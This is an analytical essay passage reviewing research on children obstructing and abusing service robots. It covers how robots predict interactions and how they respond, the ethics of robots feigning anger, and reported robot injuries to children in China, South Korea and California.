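Other researchers have tried to predict what people will do using only what the robot can see. In an early attempt, *Early Recognition of Human Activities from First-Person Videos Using Onset Representations*, Ryoo, Fuchs and colleagues (2014) mounted a camera on a humanoid robot and asked people to be friendly to it, be hostile to it or avoid it. The friendly acts were handshakes and hugs, and the hostile ones were punches and thrown objects.

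Their method detects small preparatory movements, which they call onsets. A person usually reaches for an object before throwing it, and often waves before shaking hands. Each onset detector is unreliable on its own, so the software tracks how strongly each one has responded over the past few seconds and combines this with the video of the action itself.

The researchers scored the method by average precision, which summarises how many of a system's alarms are correct across all alarm thresholds, with 1 as a perfect score. Given half of an action, the method scored 0.473, compared with 0.263 for a standard classifier without onsets. Given the whole action, the scores were 0.729 and 0.620. Onsets therefore helped most before the action was over, especially with throwing.

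This probably wouldn't carry over to a shopping mall. The dataset has eight sets of videos, each with one person acting on request. A person asked to throw an object at a robot reaches for the object in plain view, but a seven-year-old may kick the robot in passing. Once a robot has seen half of a punch, it also has only a fraction of a second left to react. It could stop its arms in that time, which might spare the child's fingers, but it couldn't move away.

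Most later systems predict only whether a person will interact with the robot, not whether the interaction will be hostile or friendly. In *Self-Supervised Prediction of the Intention to Interact with a Service Robot* (2023), the robot produces its own training data by tracking everyone nearby, recording who eventually interacts with it, and using these outcomes to label what it saw earlier. While it works, it updates the probability that each person will interact, and it can react when that probability passes a threshold. The same method might work for predicting obstruction, because a robot can record when someone stopped it from moving without anyone having to watch hours of video. It would still need help to tell a child who blocked it on purpose from one who wasn't looking.

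Few passers-by interact with a robot, so a system that predicts interaction has few real examples to learn from. *Real-Time Human-Robot Interaction Intent Detection Using RGB-based Pose and Emotion Cues* (2025) adds artificial sequences of body poses and facial emotions to the real ones. The system needs only an ordinary colour camera, and its developers ran it on a real robot in an uncontrolled setting.

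The largest collection of real examples is from Lorenzo-Louis, Amadio and colleagues (2026), in *HUI360*. They placed a stationary robot with a tray of snacks, stickers and pins in nine indoor locations, on 20 days over three months, and filmed the surroundings with a 360-degree camera. The collection has 4,310 tracks, each following one person. Of these, 375 include an interaction, defined as the person's outline in the image overlapping the tray, as when someone takes a sticker.

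In two locations that were not in the training data, the best model reached an AUC of 0.91 about a second before contact. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who will touch the tray than to one who won't, so guessing gives 0.5. Accuracy drops quickly as the model predicts further ahead. On tracks long enough to compare, the AUC was 0.97 a third of a second before contact, 0.89 at one second and 0.77 at two.

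At its average speed, the Osaka robot would move about 30 centimetres in one second and 60 in two. A warning of one or two seconds gives it time to brake or say something, but not to go and find an adult. The Osaka simulator was able to forecast a full minute ahead because it predicted what groups of children tend to do, not whether a particular child was about to reach out. A robot working among children could use long forecasts to help it avoid bad situations, and short ones to help it avoid hurting someone if a bad situation arises anyway.

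The two kinds of system also predict different events. Under the HUI360 definition, a child who takes a sticker and says thank you has interacted with the robot, but a child who stands in front of it for four minutes without touching it has not. A robot that moved away from everyone likely to touch its tray would be unable to hand out stickers.

Lorenzo-Louis and colleagues may have excluded the episodes most relevant to children. They left out 15% of their episodes for several reasons, including tracking failures, requests for removal and a large amount of "abnormal" behaviour that they attributed to the robot's novelty. Excluding that behaviour made sense for their purpose, because they wanted data on everyday use after people had got used to the robot. But curiosity about a new robot is what brings many children to it, and the children who still waved at long-running delivery robots in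 Seoul suggest that this curiosity may not fade quickly. A model trained on the remaining data will have learned from fewer examples of the behaviour that a robot is likely to encounter near a school.

### People still predict better than software

People seem to get information from these videos that the models cannot yet get. *Social Intuition vs. Machine Reasoning* (Lorenzo-Louis, Luvison and Ivaldi, 2026) compared human judges with several kinds of software on 100 of the tracks. Both had to predict whether the person would take something from the tray, or put something on it, within the next two seconds. In 25 of the tracks, the person did. The other 75 were hard cases because each clip ended about a second before the person's closest approach to the robot, rather than as they walked away.

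When the judges saw only a moving stick figure over a still background, they did slightly better than the best model trained on such figures. Their mean F1 score was 0.57, and the model's was 0.49. F1 combines the share of interactions caught with the share of "yes" answers that were correct. With the full video, the judges' score rose to 0.77. They caught 86% of the interactions, and 71% of their "yes" answers were correct.

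Vision-language models, which answer questions about images or video in words, did not gain in the same way. The best score among the six was 0.57, from a single cropped picture of the person. Given video, several models tended to answer "yes" for anyone who was approaching. One of the small models answered "yes" in all 100 cases, so it caught every interaction but did not distinguish interactions from other cases. The judges could also use signs such as a glance at the tray or full hands, which people combine with little effort.

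With only 25 interactions, each one that a model catches or misses changes its detection rate by four percentage points, and newer models may do better. Size alone doesn't seem to guarantee better predictions, since the best score came from a model with 35 billion parameters, not the one with 2.4 trillion. The best vision-language model was also too slow, taking 3.4 seconds per clip to predict something that would happen in about one second. The stick-figure models took less than a fiftieth of a second, not counting the time needed to extract the figure from the video.

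### Moving a predictor to another robot

A company with a good predictor will want to reuse it on its next robot in another city. In the HUI360 study, Lorenzo-Louis and colleagues tested this using recordings from the wheeled waste bins in New York, where interaction meant putting something in the bin. A model trained on the tray robot reached an AUC of 0.84 on the bins, compared with 0.88 for one trained on the bins themselves. The difference is small, but AUC only measures whether the model ranks people in the right order. A robot also needs a threshold to decide which people to act on.

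In *Fixed-Reference Pose Residuals*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained models on one robot's data, chose the best threshold for that robot, and then applied both the models and the threshold to the other robot. The neural networks that used people's position and size in the image caught at most 4% of interactions with the bins and at most 17% of those with the tray robot. The models still ranked people reasonably well, but all the scores had shrunk, so hardly anyone passed the threshold.

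A rule with no training did better on the bins. It ranks people by how large they appear in the last frame, and it caught 61% of the interactions. It also raised a false alarm for 13% of the people who walked on. Only 3% of the people in the test touched a bin, so out of 1,000 passers-by the rule would correctly flag 18 and wrongly flag about 130. That might be acceptable for a robot that greets people, but a robot that drove away at each alarm would usually be avoiding someone who had no interest in it. In the other direction, from the bins to the tray robot, the same rule caught only 1% of interactions.

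Apparent size works because it indicates distance, but a child looks smaller than an adult at the same distance. A 1.2-metre child one metre from the camera fills as much of the image's height as a 1.7-metre adult at 1.4 metres. With a threshold based on adults, the robot would not notice an approaching child until the child was closer than an adult would be.

Yang and colleagues found that whether a person was facing the camera meant the same thing for both robots, but the tilt of the head meant opposite things. One possible reason is the height of the camera, since a person interested in a low robot looks down at it and a person interested in a tall one doesn't. If that is right, head tilt could also mislead a single robot that meets both adults and children, because a five-year-old may look up at a camera that an adult looks down at.

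The Osaka formula would have the same problem with thresholds. Its constant, −3.084, reflects how common abuse was in one mall with one robot. Suppose the odds of abuse on some pavement are a fifth of those in the mall, and group size and time have the same effect. Four children after 30 seconds would then mean a risk of about 6%, but the robot would still calculate 23% and leave far too often. An operator could correct this by re-estimating the constant from local records, but this would be slow where abuse is rare. If one interaction in 50 is abusive, the robot needs about 500 interactions to collect ten examples of abuse.

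## Can a robot stop children by answering back, withdrawing or calling for help?

A robot can leave early only if it detects trouble coming and has somewhere to go. On a narrow pavement it may have no way out, and the first sign of trouble may be a child already standing in front of it. Researchers have tried having robots respond by asking the child to move, pushing on, shutting down, acting angry or trying to get someone else to step in. Only shutting down and acting angry have reduced children's misbehaviour in an experiment, and both worked under conditions that don't exist on a street.

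### Asking and pushing on

In the Osaka mall, Brščić and colleagues had the robot make polite, strong and emotional requests. According to Nishiwaki and colleagues, none of these seems to work well. Brščić and colleagues also had the robot keep going when children blocked it, but the children soon overpowered it.

Pushing forward is not a promising way for a robot to get past a child. If its motors are weak enough to be safe against a six-year-old's shins, a six-year-old can hold it back. Stronger motors would overpower the child but might hurt them.

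Requests fail even though children understand them. In a later laboratory experiment by Nishiwaki and colleagues, one version of a robot only asked children to move aside. Of the 23 children, 14 described it as kind, but the children still blocked it an average of four to five times each within a few minutes. An adult who says "move, please" can then take the child's hand or fetch a parent, but a robot usually just asks again, which rewards a child who wants to know what it will say next.

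Children may also doubt that a robot has the right to give them orders. *Who's the Boss?* (2026) found that children see robots as less legitimate authorities than people, and accept a robot's control more readily in areas where they feel less competent. Most seven-year-olds probably feel competent at walking around a shopping mall, so they may be less willing to accept a robot's control there. Children in the study let a teacher robot act on its own judgement, but expected a robot that they were mentoring to defer to them. The study did not include a delivery robot, but I guess that children would treat one more like the robot they mentored than like the teacher.

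Chang, Rea and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots*, looked for a way for robots to get people to comply without being harsh. They asked 11 researchers who had secretly operated robots in experiments how they hid this from participants, and then designed a robot that did the opposite. It chatted freely, varied its reply times, moved at uneven speeds and responded to people without looking at them. In an online experiment, 942 people watched videos of a robot, and those who saw these behaviours were more likely to comply with its requests, even though they rated its authority lower. The finding may not apply to children in a mall, because they ignore the robot for the sake of a game, and the participants had no game to give up.

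### A tortoise that hides in its shell

*Designing Shelly, a Robot* (Ku, Choi and colleagues, 2018) describes Shelly, a robot tortoise from South Korea built to discourage children from abusing it while keeping them interested. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Robotic Tortoise Helps Kids to Learn*, it is big enough for five to seven children to play with at once. Lights and vibration sensors cover the shell, and the head and four limbs wiggle when children touch it. If a child hits, kicks or lifts it, Shelly pulls in its head and limbs, turns off its lights and stops responding for a fixed time.

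The length of that time turned out to matter a great deal.

| Time in the shell | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds | Abuse increased |
| 14 seconds | Abuse fell significantly, compared with a robot that never hid |
| 28 seconds | Children got bored and left |

The researchers' explanation is that children find a short retreat entertaining. A child hits the tortoise, it vanishes, and a moment later it comes back out. When it stays hidden for 14 seconds, the wait is dull. This seems right to me, and it suggests that the best time depends on the robot and on how patient the children are, so other designers could use 14 seconds as a starting point for their tests.

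The study is hard to apply to a public robot because the children were told before they played that Shelly would get scared and hide if they abused it. The result therefore reflects both a rule that an adult stated in advance and a penalty for breaking it. A delivery robot can't brief every child on its route, and a child who doesn't know the rule may think a robot that stays still for 14 seconds has broken down.

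The other feature is that the children wanted something from Shelly. Going still is a penalty only if the child wants the robot to keep moving. A child who blocks a delivery robot to see whether it will stop gets what they wanted when it stops. Jason Choi, one of Shelly's designers, proposes that working robots greet people warmly and withhold the greeting from anyone who mistreats them. That might work on a child who likes being greeted, but a child who came to block the robot would lose nothing they wanted.

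Choi also argues that verbal warnings and escapes tend to excite children's curiosity and so encourage more abuse. His company's earlier service robot, AROUND, sounded a warning when it detected abuse, but this did not reduce abuse effectively. The claim about warnings fits what happened in Osaka, but the escape planner's trial gave weak evidence against the claim about escapes.

Shelly's most useful result may be that children restrained each other. When one child's blow sent the tortoise into its shell, those who still wanted to play complained and eventually held back the child who had hit it. Children who had met Shelly in earlier tests told newcomers that it was a tortoise that you pet and don't hit. In the Osaka escalation model, the company of other children draws a child further into abuse. With Shelly, the other children discouraged abuse because one child's violence spoiled the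 fun for the whole group. Age limits this effect, as most of the two- to four-year-olds hit the robot without realising that this was wrong until their parents told them.

Withdrawal can also provoke people. The insult that Blair and colleagues recorded in the church came just after their talking head ended a conversation. The visitor had lost nothing they wanted and had been snubbed by a machine in front of friends.

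### Drawing in bystanders

An adult can stop abuse that the robot can't, so several teams have studied what makes people step in. In *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse with Social Mechanisms*, Tan, Vázquez and colleagues (2018) tested 48 adults one at a time. Each sat in a small room with Cozmo, a toy robot that fits in one hand, and a 24-year-old man who pretended to be another participant. The two people took turns at a test of Braille letters, and the experimenter left the room. Whenever the man got an answer wrong, he abused the robot, at first by insulting it and later by lifting it, pushing its head down, shaking it and knocking it over.

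In a third of the sessions Cozmo ignored all this. In another third it made a sad movement and then went blank for 15 seconds. In the rest it acted sad at first and angry later.

Of the 48 people, 45 set the robot upright again, 38 of them in front of the man, after about seven seconds on average. Nobody told him outright to stop, but just over half made a remark that discouraged him, usually a mild one such as asking why he was angry.

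The robot's response made no significant difference to how many people helped, though nearly everyone righted the robot whatever it did, which left little room for a difference on that measure. People who saw the robot shut down rated their distress higher, at 5.71 out of 7 on average, than those who saw it act sad and angry, at 4.46. They also thought the verbal abuse was worse. All five people who called the robot annoying had seen the emotional version. Tan and colleagues suggest that the angry robot may have looked able to defend itself. If so, a robot that shouts at a child may give nearby adults the impression that it doesn't need their help.

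Connolly, Mocz and colleagues (2020) tested whether people are more likely to step in when a robot is mistreated if other robots respond sadly. In the experiment, described in IEEE Spectrum's *Can Robots Keep Humans from Abusing Other Robots?*, a participant and a researcher posing as another participant built structures from blocks with three Cozmo robots. One robot kept making mistakes, and the researcher insulted it, shook it and threw it across the table. Each time, the robot made a sad face and shut down for ten seconds. Participants were more likely to step in when the other two robots turned towards it and acted sad than when they did nothing.

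The robots' sadness may not fully explain the effect, because in that condition the researcher abusing the robot also remarked that the others "looked sad for him". Such a remark makes it easier to object, and a child kicking a delivery robot is unlikely to make one. Participants' survey answers also gave no sign that the sad robots had made them feel more empathy or see the treatment as more abusive, so the reason for the effect is unclear.

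Both experiments made helping easy. The participant was the only person who could help, had already been working with the robot, and faced a man who posed no threat. In the street, more people share the responsibility. One of Tan and colleagues' participants didn't step in because they assumed someone else was watching, and people who pass a company's robot have more reason to assume this. Others said it wasn't their place to tell a stranger how to treat an object.

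People who disapprove of robot abuse do not reliably step in to stop it. In *The morality of abusing a robot*, Bartneck and Keijsers (2020) showed people videos of a human and a robot being abused in the same way, and found no significant difference in how moral the abuse seemed. But in *Can Robots Be Bullied?*, Sanoubari, Young and colleagues (2021) found that people were less willing to step in for a robot than for a human, although most thought both kinds of bullying were wrong.

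Getting passers-by to notice a robot can be difficult. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, put a robot that looked like a delivery robot on the street for nine days and staged situations in which it got stuck. When it needed help, a pair of lenses flipped open, and anyone who bent down to look could read what the problem was. Most people walked past. The researchers added a flagpole that waved and pointed at people, but this did not significantly increase the response. They then added a two-note beep. They had avoided spoken appeals partly because people in an earlier laboratory study had found them impolite.

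Other children are usually closer than any adult. Marynel Vázquez, who worked on both Cozmo experiments, told IEEE Spectrum that she expects children to be willing to help too, especially if they know what good a bystander can do. Research on bullying between children gives a rough idea of how often peers intervene. Tan and colleagues cite one study in which peers stepped in during 20 to 25% of episodes, and another in which more than half of such interventions stopped the bullying. Together these suggest that peers end at least one episode in ten, so their help would be useful, but a designer could not rely on it.

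Vázquez recommends that a mistreated robot express sadness and shut down for a few seconds. This is reasonable for adult onlookers, though the first experiment found only that it upset them more and did not show that more of them acted. It could backfire with the child doing the hitting, because the display that most affects adults may also be the one the child most wants to see again. A ten-second shutdown falls between the seven seconds that made Shelly more fun to hit and the 14 that made it less so. Nishiwaki and colleagues also mention an early social robot, Sparky, whose makers reported anecdotally that acting angry calmed aggressive boys somewhat, while its other emotional displays tended to make things worse.

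### Three ways of acting angry

Nishiwaki and colleagues followed up on the suggestion about anger. They focused on the start of an episode, when a single child is blocking the robot, because the escalation study had suggested that abuse becomes very hard to stop once several children join in.

To find out what an angry robot should do, they showed ten members of their laboratory videos of children abusing the robot in the mall, and asked how they would react in its place. The answers fell into three groups, which became three kinds of anger. The furious robot spins left and right, swings an arm as if to shake the child off, and says things like "Get out of the way, now!" in a loud, fast, high voice. The quiet robot looks down, moves its arm as though clenching a fist, and says in a low voice that it is getting really angry. The scolding robot points at the child and lectures. (Some of those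 interviewed would have called the police, which the team did not count as an expression of anger.)

A robot that flew into a rage at once would seem unnatural, so the team gave it an anger score between 0 and 100. If A is the current score and t the number of seconds that pass, the new score is:

- min(100, A + 2t) while someone is blocking the robot
- max(0, A − 0.5t) while nobody is

Below a score of 65, the robot only makes polite requests. It acts mildly angry from 65 and strongly angry from 95. If a child keeps standing in front of a calm robot, the robot will act mildly angry after 65 ÷ 2 = 32.5 seconds and strongly angry after 47.5 seconds. It calms down much more slowly, needing 70 seconds without obstruction to go from a score of 100 back to polite requests.

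Because the score rises four times as fast as it falls, it climbs over time for any child who blocks the robot more than a fifth of the time. If a child does so for 15 seconds in every minute, the score rises by 30 points and falls by 22.5, a net gain of 7.5. The robot will respond to that child with mild anger in the sixth minute. This seems a sensible way to treat persistence, since stepping aside now and then doesn't reset the score.

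Under this rule, the robot keeps one score for all children, which would cause a problem only outside the laboratory. If a boy drives the score up to 100 and runs off, it will still be at 85 thirty seconds later. A three-year-old who then wanders into the robot's path will get an angry reaction straight away, with no polite request first. To prevent this, the robot would need a separate score for each child. It would then have to keep track of which child is which, and a camera at knee height does this badly.

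### The experiment with 23 children

The children were aged seven to nine. Each did arithmetic for six minutes and then had a six-minute "break" in a room where a robot was driving back and forth. A student from the laboratory stood in the robot's way to show what it would do, and invited the child to try. Once the child had seen the robot's reactions, the student sat in a corner and intervened only to encourage the child after three and five minutes if the child had stopped interacting with the robot. Every child went through this four times, with three angry versions of the robot and one that stayed polite. All four versions were the same machine with different hats and name tags.

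Children blocked the furious robot 37% less often than the polite one, an average of 2.91 times per session compared with 4.65. They did not block the quietly angry or scolding robots significantly more or less often than the polite one. The total time children spent in the robot's way did not differ significantly between any of the versions.

One of the printed statistics is wrong. The paper gives the overall test for the number of obstructions as F(3, 66) = 12.696, p = .013. F compares the differences between conditions with the remaining variation, and a value of 12.696 would mean a p-value of about one in a million. The paper also reports an effect size, Cohen's f, of .42, which implies an F of .42² × 66 ÷ 3 = 3.88. That gives a p-value of .013, which matches the paper. So the F value is probably a misprint and the conclusion still holds.

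However, the size of the effect is uncertain. Judging from the p-value for the furious and polite robots (.011, corrected for six comparisons), the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.8 obstructions per session. The number of obstructions also varied far more between children than between robots, and which robot a child met explained only about 3% of the variation. Some children hardly seemed to care how angry the robot got, and four spent less than ten seconds in its way across all four sessions.

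Nishiwaki and colleagues conclude that not all kinds of anger are equally effective, but their data don't establish this. Furious anger worked better than politeness and scolding didn't, but the claim requires a difference between the furious and scolding robots, and that difference was not significant. The team also deliberately gave the scolding robot sentences slightly too hard for children, hoping that it would seem intelligent. It did, and one child compared it to a company president, but the experiment is a poor test of scolding if seven-year-olds couldn't follow what the robot said.

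After the sessions the children talked about the robots in their own words.

| Children who called the robot | Polite | Furious | Quiet | Scolding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 4 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Scary | 0 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Kind or polite | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers suspect that the furious response worked because it frightened children, though they didn't measure fear directly. The table gives this only mild support, since nine children called the furious robot scary and seven called the scolding one scary. Curiosity also worked against fear. Thirteen of the 23 children said the robot's behaviour interested or amused them, and one said they felt sorry for it, "but I give priority to curiosity".

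For an operator, the lack of a clear change in total obstruction time is a bigger problem than the uncertain size of the effect, because a robot blocked three times for a total of two minutes loses as much time as one blocked five times for the same total. Total time was lower on average with the furious robot, and a few children who blocked every version for very long periods may have hidden a real difference, but 23 children are too few to tell.

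Many children also walked close behind the robot or beside it, where it did not react. One found the lack of reaction strange because a person would have minded. The paper doesn't report whether children did this more with the angry robots. If anger does move children from the front of a robot to the back, they may end up where the sensors cover them less well and where a sudden stop or reversal could knock them over.

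### What an invitation to misbehave changes

The biggest obstacle to applying these results in a mall is that an adult had told the children to block the robot. The team did this because they needed each child to block it four times. They also point out that children in the mall often started blocking the robot after seeing somebody else do it, and that most of their participants, once left alone, paid the student almost no attention.

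But the children in the laboratory knew they wouldn't get into trouble, because an adult had invited them to block the robot. A boy who blocks a robot in a mall knows that he might, and an angry voice may remind him of it. The anger could therefore have been less effective in the laboratory than it would be in public. It could equally have been more effective, because the invitation brought in children who would never have blocked a robot by themselves and who were perhaps easily put off. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

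The experiment also tested children alone, although they usually aren't alone in the mall. A child who is frightened by an angry robot when alone may find it hilarious in front of three friends, who may then want a turn at provoking it. The experiment didn't test groups, although most of the danger comes from them. It also measured only obstruction, and nobody knows whether a robot's anger makes a child who is about to kick it more or less likely to do so.

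### Leave or stay?

Leaving avoids all these uncertainties, which is part of the case for it. A robot that moves off doesn't frighten anyone or have to persuade a child to stop. It also acts sooner. The angry robot takes 47.5 seconds to reach its strongest response, and in that time the Osaka robot could have covered about 15 metres at its average speed.

A robot that withdraws to avoid abuse interrupts its task and leaves children who would have done it no harm. The Osaka formula gives a 14% risk of abuse when three children have been with the robot for 30 seconds. A robot that left at that point would leave about six harmless groups for every one that would have abused it. If its job is to give directions or hand out leaflets, it will have stopped serving children because of what a minority of them do, and the children it leaves won't know why.

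A robot that stays can keep providing its service, but anything it does may become part of the game, as happened in the failures. Repeated requests gave children more to listen to, a seven-second retreat gave them a trick to repeat, and a robot that pushed on became an opponent. The two successes were less entertaining because the tortoise became boring and the other robot became unpleasant. Boring children is much better than being unpleasant to them, because it frightens nobody and a child who has lost interest leaves, whereas one who is both scared and curious may come back with friends.

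I would combine staying and leaving. A robot can stay while children are merely interested, answer them once, and leave if that doesn't work, as long as they haven't already surrounded it.

### Frightening and deceiving children

Nishiwaki and colleagues discuss at length whether a robot should act angry at all. In favour, they argue that stopping abuse may matter for the children themselves. Children who get used to treating robots badly may treat people worse, and in a school that already has trouble with bullying, a robot that lets children do anything to it sets a bad example. The researchers think a limited show of anger might be acceptable in such a school if parents and teachers agree.

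This argument depends on habits carrying over from robots to people, which the researchers offer as a possibility, not a finding. If habits do carry over, that is also a reason against using the angry robot. Children who learn from how they treat robots can presumably also learn from how robots behave, and they could learn from a furious robot that shouting gets people out of their way.

A more direct argument for anger is that it might prevent an injury. Most parents would rather their child had a fright than a crushed finger. The argument is convincing when the danger is immediate and nothing else will work, but it doesn't justify frightening a child who is only standing in front of a slow robot, because the robot can stop.

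Nishiwaki and colleagues raise the objection that a robot should perhaps never frighten or hurt people, even if that is the best way to stop abuse. They suggest that people should instead learn not to abuse robots, much as children learn not to mistreat animals. They also ask who would be responsible if a robot frightened a child badly. Nobody has a good answer for a robot on a street, where the parents have not agreed to anything and the company that wrote the angry lines isn't there to see the child cry. A small child may also freeze with fear. The robot would register this as continued obstruction and act increasingly angry.

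They answer the strict view by comparing the robot to a dog. If we keep poking a dog, we expect it to get angry and don't blame it. Designers already give robots many artificial emotions, and they ask why anger should be the exception.

The comparison fails because a dog's growl is a true warning that it may bite, while a robot's anger is a bluff, or ought to be. Several of the children seem to have worked this out. One said that robots don't have a heart, and another that "Robots do not hit, but a person might". But 15 of the 23 children said that at least some of the robots had seemed troubled, so many of them were at least partly taken in. A pretended smile is also false, but a child loses little by believing it. A child who believes pretended anger is frightened for no reason, and one who sees through it learns to ignore a robot's raised voice, even when the warning is real.

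Gentler responses can still involve pretence, as when a robot tortoise hides because it is "scared". *Preliminary Prototyping of Avoidance Behaviors Triggered by a User's Physical Approach* (2025) proposes a robot whose "dislike" builds up and fades much like the anger score. The paper warns that rejection can cause psychological harm even when it comes from a robot, especially a familiar one. It recommends telling users beforehand how the robot behaves, which is possible in a home or a classroom but not with strangers on a pavement. It also proposes pushing people away and mock strikes, provided they don't hurt. I would rule these out near children, because an arm set to touch an adult's chest is level with a child's face.

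A robot can avoid deceiving children by saying only what is true, for instance that it has stopped because someone is in front of it and, if staff have been called and are coming, that help is on the way. The polite robot in the laboratory truthfully said it was on patrol, and children blocked it anyway, so honesty alone won't get children to move. They might move if a member of staff actually comes.

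### When each response makes sense

One plain request from the robot is worth making almost everywhere, because many people who block a robot haven't noticed that they are doing it, and a request is enough for them. A second or third request to the same child probably does more harm than good.

Going still and dull suits a robot that children want to play with, such as a guide or an entertainer, in a museum, school or other place where the same children come back and can learn the rule, especially if a member of staff explains it at the start. It does not suit a robot that children are trying to stop. Designers should test several lengths of time for the robot to stay still, since the wrong one can increase the abuse.

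Leaving suits a robot that has open space around it and a job that can wait, but a robot hemmed in on a pavement can't leave. Leaving works best before a group of children has formed.

Calling for help makes sense where someone is responsible for answering. Chang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a patrolling robot discouraged people from taking food, but a person sitting quietly did so more effectively. A mall has guards and a museum has attendants, and messaging one of them is more likely to work than showing a sad face to a crowd. On a street with no staff, the likeliest helper is a parent, who may not be paying attention.

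A robot should show anger only as a last resort, if at all. It should do so only to one child who has ignored polite requests for some time, and only where the responsible adults have agreed to it. Nishiwaki and colleagues say that a real robot should wait much longer than theirs did before showing anger, and should first try other methods.

None of this applies once a child has hold of the robot. If a child's fingers are in a joint of the robot's arm, the arm has to stop, even if that is the reaction the child wanted.

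## How have robots injured children, and what limits do safety standards set?

In most of the reported injuries, the child wasn't abusing the robot. One child was standing still, one had crouched down for a closer look and one had glanced behind him. Even a robot that responded perfectly to being obstructed or attacked could have hurt all three.

The evidence is mostly news reports, and several depend on one family's account. The reports are useful for working out what went wrong, but they can't be used to calculate an injury rate because nobody counted the hours that similar robots spent near children without hurting them.

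### Performing robots with a person at the controls

On 12 November 2025, a kindergarten class visited the science museum in Xiangyang, central China, to see a humanoid robot. An operator steered it towards the children, and it took two steps forward, raised a leg and spun round. Its foot hit a five-year-old girl in the mouth. She lost four milk teeth, two of them during later treatment, and needed three stitches. Her mother, who watched the museum's surveillance video, gave this account to the Chinese news service Ziniu News (紫牛新闻) for its article *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落 赔偿金额中未来美容修复成争议焦点* (2026).

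The girl had been standing still, so avoiding her did not require predicting her movement. A museum official blamed the operator, a contractor's employee, for misjudging the safe distance and using the controls incorrectly. Several failures would fit that explanation. The operator may have pressed the wrong button, or pressed the right one when the children were too close. The robot may have had no sensor that could cancel a kick, or one that didn't work. The family asked repeatedly for the operating logs and the operator's training records, but nine months later nobody had produced either.

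In June 2026, a humanoid robot performing martial arts at an amusement park in Urumqi, Xinjiang, hit a boy in the stomach with a spinning kick. 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), a China Newsweek report on both kicks, found no hard barrier and many children watching from close by. *Robot Kicks Small Child In Stomach During Event* (Zwiezen, 2026) cites a Shanghai Daily report that the boy was not seriously hurt, though his mother complained that staff were slow to react.

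Who or what controlled this robot is less clear. The parents said that staff were steering it, according to RT en Español's *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), but RT is a Russian state outlet and the claim lacks independent support. According to a subheading in Prada's *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (2026), engineers declared that the robot worked "as intended", but the article names no engineer and doesn't mention the claim again. If the robot was playing back a stored routine, it could have performed the kick correctly and still hit the boy, because nobody had kept him out of its way.

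On 7 June 2026, a robot dog outside a robot shop in Wuhan lunged at a two-year-old girl crouching in front of it and cut her forehead deeply. Her parent wrote online that a boy of seven or eight had started the robot with the remote control, and that staff had given no warning. A shop worker told the Chinese outlet Daxiang News (大象新闻) that staff normally supervise children who operate the robots, but the worker didn't know exactly what had happened this time (*女童好奇和机器狗互动被猛撞受伤 安全措施缺失引争议*, 2026). The police were looking into the incident, and the shop planned to put up a fence.

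Supervision seems to have failed in all three cases. Better software for predicting children's movements might not have helped, because a remote command can bypass it. A simpler safeguard would be a sensor that blocks kicks and lunges whenever anyone is within reach, even if the operator commands them. The sensor would have to be hard to switch off. At a technology fair in Shenzhen in 2016, a worker pressed "forward" instead of "back" and drove a robot into a glass panel, which broke and cut a visitor's ankle. The manufacturer said the robot's obstacle sensors were off because its face mask was open.

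Keeping children at a distance also protects them. Suppose a robot walks at one metre a second and its operator needs a second to notice a mistake and stop it. The robot travels one metre in that time, and with a 60-centimetre leg it could kick a child 1.6 metres from where it started. The child might also take a small step forward, so the sensible minimum distance is about two metres. A running child can cover that in about a second, so a fence protects children better than a line on the floor.

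China has no common rule setting this distance, according to a manager of robot shows at an amusement park, identified by China Newsweek under the pseudonym Huang Nan. Huang's park bans large, fast movements while robots interact with children, assigns each show a safety officer as well as an operator, and clears people away before any big move. Huang said such precautions depend entirely on each operator's goodwill, and that anyone who can afford a robot can enter the business. One leading manufacturer sold a humanoid for 99,000 yuan in 2025, and some newer models cost less than 10,000.

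### Robots that find their own way

In March 2024, a meal-delivery robot knocked down a child under four who was running in a restaurant in Chaozhou, in southern China. The child's left brow split open. The family sued for a little over 10,000 yuan, arguing that the restaurant had no safety signs and too little protection. The restaurant replied that staff had repeatedly asked the mother to watch her child. The court found that the restaurant had not proved it took enough care and that the child's guardian was also at fault. It ordered the restaurant to pay half the loss. 方 (2026) reports the case in *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？*, an article for the People's Daily.

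The court could divide the cost without determining why the robot failed to avoid the child. The published account doesn't show whether the robot detected the child, how fast it was going or whether it braked. If it never detected the child, it needs better sensors. If it did but expected the child to keep to a straight path, it needs a planner that allows for children swerving. If it braked as hard as it could but couldn't stop in time, it was going too fast for a room with children in it.

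On 14 November 2026, a serving robot was carrying hot beef-rib soup along a restaurant aisle in Pocheon, South Korea, when a young boy walking towards it looked behind him. They collided, and the soup spilled onto his arm, causing second-degree burns that doctors want to monitor for a year. Reports differ slightly on the moment before the collision. The Korea Daily's *Serving Robot Accident* (2026) says the boy kept walking without looking ahead. 민 (2026) reports in *서빙 로봇에 부딪친 아이, 갈비탕에 화상…“형사 고소 진행중* that the robot drew closer while he was looking back, and that they collided as he turned to go on.

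In either version, the boy's movements weren't hard to predict. Even the simplest method, which assumes that people keep moving as they are, would have predicted that he would be in the robot's path. So either the robot failed to detect him in time, or it was programmed to assume that he would step aside, as the delivery robots in Seoul were with pedestrians. It isn't clear from the reports which of these happened.

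The boy's guardian also faulted the robot's physical design, saying that it had no cover or guard to contain a spill and should have carried hot dishes lower down. A cover seems the better idea, because a lower shelf would shorten the soup's fall but put the bowl within a toddler's reach.

### The security robot at Stanford Shopping Center

Even the basic facts of an accident can be hard to establish. On 7 July 2016, a K5 security robot and a 16-month-old boy collided at a shopping centre in Palo Alto, California. His mother said the robot hit his head, knocked him face down and kept going, running over his right foot (Farber, 2016, *300 Pound Security Robot Reportedly Runs Over Toddler at California Mall*). The foot swelled but was not broken.

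Knightscope (2016), the robot's manufacturer, gave a different account in a public incident report. According to Knightscope, the boy ran towards the robot, which veered left to avoid him. He then ran backwards into its front, the robot stopped, and he fell. Knightscope also reported that the robot's sensors registered no vibration alert and its motors did not signal the fault they would normally signal on meeting an obstacle.

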